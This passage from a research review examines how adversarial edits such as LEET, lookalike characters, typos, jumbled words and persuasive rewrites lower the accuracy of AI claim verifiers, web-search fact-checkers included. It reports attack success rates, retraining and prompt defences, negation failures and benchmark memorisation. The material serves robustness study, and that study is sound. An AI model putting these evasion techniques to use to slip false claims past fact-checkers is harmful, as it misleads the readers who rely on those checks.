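| Meaningless ending | 15 | 22 | 38 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Typos | 20 | 23 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Swapped letters | 23 | 32 | 29 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Jumbled word order | 22 | 38 | 27 | 17 | 29 | 28 | 16 |
| Lookalike characters | 25 | 17 | 23 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 14 |
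| LEET | 48 | 35 | 43 | 36 | 49 | 47 | 34 |

Each rate is roughly the share of its original accuracy that a model lost, so BERT's 20% for typos means its accuracy fell by 19 percentage points.

Mistral and Gemma handled typos and synonyms better than BERT. With six examples in the prompt, Mistral scored 78.18% on claims with typos, three points above BERT, although BERT was ten points better on unaltered claims. Heavily altered claims are still a problem. LEET reduced every model's accuracy by at least a third, though it may also make claims hard for people to read.

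The reported losses from the mildest edits look too large. Contracting phrases, expanding contractions and spelling out numbers affect different claims and leave many unchanged. Yet BERT scored between 81.4% and 81.8% after each edit, more than 12 points below its original score. Much of the loss probably came from something the altered test sets had in common, such as how a program processed the text.

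Measuring other edits against the mildest ones may therefore be fairer. On that basis, typos lowered BERT's score by about 7 points and few-shot Mistral's by about 4. The meaningless ending, which repeats "and true is true" three times, lowered BERT's score by less than 2 points and Mistral's by about 4, but few-shot Llama's by 22. Mamta and Cocarascu suggest that the ending disrupts the pattern Llama picks up from the examples.

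Some edits also change a claim's correct label. In one published example, letter swapping changes the release year in a true claim about *No Way Out* from 1997 to 1979. Llama and Gemma answered "refuted", which is correct for the altered date, but the benchmark counts both answers as errors. Jumbling a claim's words can change the label too, for instance by swapping the two sides of a comparison.

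The table omits Gemma's few-shot results because the published figures conflict. The paper gives Gemma's accuracy on unaltered claims as 61.25%, but several of its success rates imply a starting accuracy of about 53%. In a separate breakdown by claim type, Gemma does much better with examples than without, the reverse of the main results. The survey by Liu and colleagues says Gemma generalises best both with and without examples, but these figures are too inconsistent to support that.

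### What examples, reasoning and retraining changed

Asking Mistral to think step by step made it more accurate on most types of edited claims. On claims with typos, its accuracy rose from 66.98% to 73.50%. The success rate of attacks also rose for most edits, but only because accuracy on unaltered claims improved even more. Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on jumbled claims and on LEET.

Mamta and Cocarascu also retrained BERT on edited claims, which helped with some edits and not others:

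| Edit | Success rate before retraining (%) | Success rate after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LEET | 48.2 | 17.1 |
| Phonetic spelling | 28.5 | 16.4 |
| Lookalike characters | 24.6 | 19.0 |
| Deleted letters | 19.7 | 19.0 |
| Swapped letters | 23.5 | 23.6 |

The first three edits take their replacements from fixed dictionaries, so BERT could learn the replacements. Random deletions and swaps produce new misspellings each time, and retraining hardly helped against them. BERT's accuracy on ordinary claims stayed at about 93% or higher.

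The researchers put six edited examples next to six ordinary ones in Mistral's prompt. The attacks' success rate fell from 49% to 39% for LEET and from 29% to 18% for jumbled words, but it rose from 7% to 11% for the meaningless ending and from 6% to 11% for inserted letters. A few examples in a prompt therefore seem a less dependable defence than retraining, even against the edits they illustrate.

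### Negation in newer models

FactEval has no edit that adds or removes a negation. The nearest one shortens "did not" to "didn't", which leaves the meaning alone.

Earlier language models often ignored negation. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reports that larger versions of GPT-neo were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

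Newer models do much better on questions of this kind. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 simple logic questions and four variants of each, all to be answered "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". The last column of the table gives the share of questions for which a model got the original and all four variants right.

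| Model | Original question (%) | One negation added (%) | Double negation (%) | All five right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 94.6 | 84.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 93.1 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9 | 92.3 | 95.4 | 86.6 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 99.1 | 98.0 | 96.9 |

The last column is a demanding measure because a model that got each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 77% of the time. But GPT-5.4-mini clearly has more trouble with some variants than others, scoring 98.7% on passive-voice questions and 84.6% on double negation.

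Reasoning helped most when several negations occurred together. On the 50 questions about nested negation, GPT-5.4 got all five versions right 50% of the time without reasoning and 94% with it. But on questions about "all" and "some", reasoning reduced that figure from 92% to 20%. GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" 119 times in 250 questions and was wrong every time. A verifier that behaved this way would overuse "not enough info", as Papelo did in 2019.

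Negation is harder when a model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as what the capital of Spain is, then asked what it is not. After answering the original question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated version 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. The rate ranged from 37% to 71% across eight models, and the open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

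Yoon and colleagues traced the computation inside several open models. Negation weakened the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthened others that favour a different answer of the same type, such as Paris instead of Madrid. If the original answer has strong support, the model may still give it despite the negation. A verifier that judges claims from memory could therefore be most likely to miss a "not" in claims about facts it knows well.

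However, people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. A claim verifier also has evidence to compare with the claim and only has to choose a label. These results therefore suggest that negation could cause problems for verifiers, but they are weak evidence of how often a current verifier would get a negated claim wrong.

### Ordinary rewriting of scientific claims

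People often use language models to polish text with no intent to deceive. The October 2026 study *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* tested whether such polishing affects the verdicts of eleven open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, that checked scientific claims against an image of a table or figure.

Each claim came with an original image that supported it and an altered image that refuted it. Paired accuracy, or P-Acc, is the share of claims for which a model gave the right verdict on both images. Like the symmetric test set, this measure gives no credit to a model that judges only the claim's wording. Random guessing would score 0.25.

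The table compares P-Acc on the original claims with P-Acc after three of the rewrites. The first column of numbers gives the F1 score, which counts each claim and image separately.

| Model | F1, original | P-Acc, original | Grammar corrected | Made to impress reviewers | More cautious tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.824 | 0.610 | 0.585 | 0.565 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.805 | 0.617 | 0.609 | 0.577 | 0.604 |
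| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.739 | 0.516 | 0.529 | 0.513 | 0.543 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.699 | 0.208 | 0.190 | 0.193 | 0.135 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.658 | 0.041 | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.037 |

Rewriting had little effect on most models. P-Acc changed by a statistically significant amount for only three of the eleven, and one of those improved. But stable scores don't always mean a model is robust. InternVL3-2B's scores changed very little because it nearly always gave both images the same verdict. A model that answered "supported" every time would have an F1 of 0.667 and a P-Acc of zero.

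A cautious tone had the most consistent effect, making all eleven models more inclined to accept claims that the image refuted. For Gemma-4-31B, the estimated probability of "supported" on such claims rose from 0.315 to 0.393. Verdicts seldom changed because most probabilities were too close to 0 or 1 for a small shift to cross the halfway point. Claims on which a model is less certain could be more vulnerable.

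Part of this shift may be justified, since "roughly 30%" is harder to refute than "30%". The effect remained after the researchers removed rewrites with hedges before numbers or comparisons, but their filter could have missed other changes in meaning. Four people checked a sample of rewrites and judged 81.8% consistent with the originals. If a third of the remaining 18% changed a verdict, that alone would explain Gemma's five-point loss.

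The rewrites were not designed to cause errors, and each claim had only one of each kind. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the severe losses that Leite and colleagues found for Llama and Mistral when they chose the worst of 15 persuasive rewrites.

### Verifiers that search the web

*DECEIVE-AFC* covers systems that search online for their own evidence. Its attacks, developed against a stand-in model, also worked on the verifiers HiSS, LEMMA and DEFAME. The test used 1,642 real claims, about half of them true. For comparison, the researchers tried four edits from FactEval: LEET, lookalike characters, swapped letters and phonetic spelling.

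| Verifier | Accuracy, original claims (%) | Accuracy, FactEval edits (%) | Accuracy, adapted attack (%) | Success rate, FactEval edits (%) | Success rate, adapted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5 | 69.1–73.4 | 61.9 | 4.3–8.5 | 19.5 |
| LEMMA | 66.1 | 55.2–59.7 | 51.1 | 6.7–12.1 | 18.8 |
| DEFAME | 78.7 | 70.6–73.1 | 53.7 | 5.8–8.9 | 31.4 |

The results for HiSS leave out LEET, because it often refused to judge claims disguised that way.

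The adapted attack brought LEMMA and DEFAME close to the 50% expected from guessing. The FactEval edits lowered scores less, but the difference on LEMMA was modest, where LEET lowered the score by 11 points and the adapted attack by 15. The researchers conclude that existing claim attacks generalise poorly to verifiers that search the web, but their evidence covers only changes to spelling and characters. They didn't test the hand-written rules, multi-hop claims or date changes from 2019, though their own attack includes claims that need several facts.

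The comparison also favours the adapted attack because it could refine each claim up to ten times, while the FactEval edits were random.

One possible cause of the losses is that the original claims come from published fact-checks. The researchers note that their stand-in model could often find an article containing the exact claim and its verdict. A rewrite might stop the search from finding that article. This would still be a weakness in a deployed system, but the losses would be a poor measure of how well the system reasons from evidence.

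The researchers suggest two defences but test neither. One is to fine-tune the language model on pairs of original and adversarial claims. The other is to add checks between the stages, so the system can correct a misread claim, a poor search query or an unreliable source before it reaches a verdict. The second seems more promising against unfamiliar attacks, because the gains from FactEval's retraining and from the altered-number experiments depended heavily on the edits used in training.

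### Why comparisons with 2019 are uncertain

Hand-written rules lowered the accuracy of six systems by 11 to 29 points in tests by Thorne and Vlachos. Mistral's losses on FactEval were smaller, but the results are not directly comparable because the edits differ and Mistral received the evidence instead of having to find it.

The comparison is even harder because FEVER has been public since 2018, so a language model may have learned both the facts in Wikipedia and the dataset itself. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that language models beat chance on FEVEROUS, HoVer and ClimateFEVER when given only the claim, and that adding gold evidence raised accuracy by at most 20 points. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4.1 without search averaged 84.0 across nine datasets on a measure of how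 well it ranked claims by truth, compared with 76.5 for a small model with retrieved evidence.

Knowing the facts probably makes a verifier look more robust at using evidence than it is. If a model knows who directed a film, it can recognise a false claim about the director in many wordings. Memorising the dataset would instead make a verifier look less robust than it is. A model that remembers a claim and its label would do unusually well on the original and lose that advantage after a rewrite, so the measured drop in performance would be too large.

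Current models seem to have memorised parts of some benchmarks. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to guess a hidden answer option. All three succeeded more often on existing benchmarks than on newly written questions. The test used multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't establish how much of FEVER the models remember. Newer claims avoid this memorisation problem, and *RealFactBench* (2025) reports significantly worse results on claims from after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

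The wording of the prompt can matter as much as an attack. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested language models on checking whether citations are genuine, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false alarm rate from 58.0% to 21.2%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so comparisons between models that share a prompt are more reliable than any single figure. According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the character that separates the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. Such sensitivity to formatting could partly explain few-shot Llama's large loss from a meaningless ending.

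FactEval's models are also small and old by late 2026 standards, and larger ones may handle typos and synonyms better. But high accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee robustness. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested four leading chatbots on questions about recent news, which they answered correctly 88% to 96% of the time. When the questions contained false details, Grok 4 scored 70%, while GPT-5 scored 19%, barely above chance with six possible answers. This task differs from verifying a claim against given evidence, but a verifier that searches the web must also detect false details. GPT-5.4 Pro had a similar problem with hidden numbers in Aarnes and Setty's tests, although it caught most of the other altered figures.
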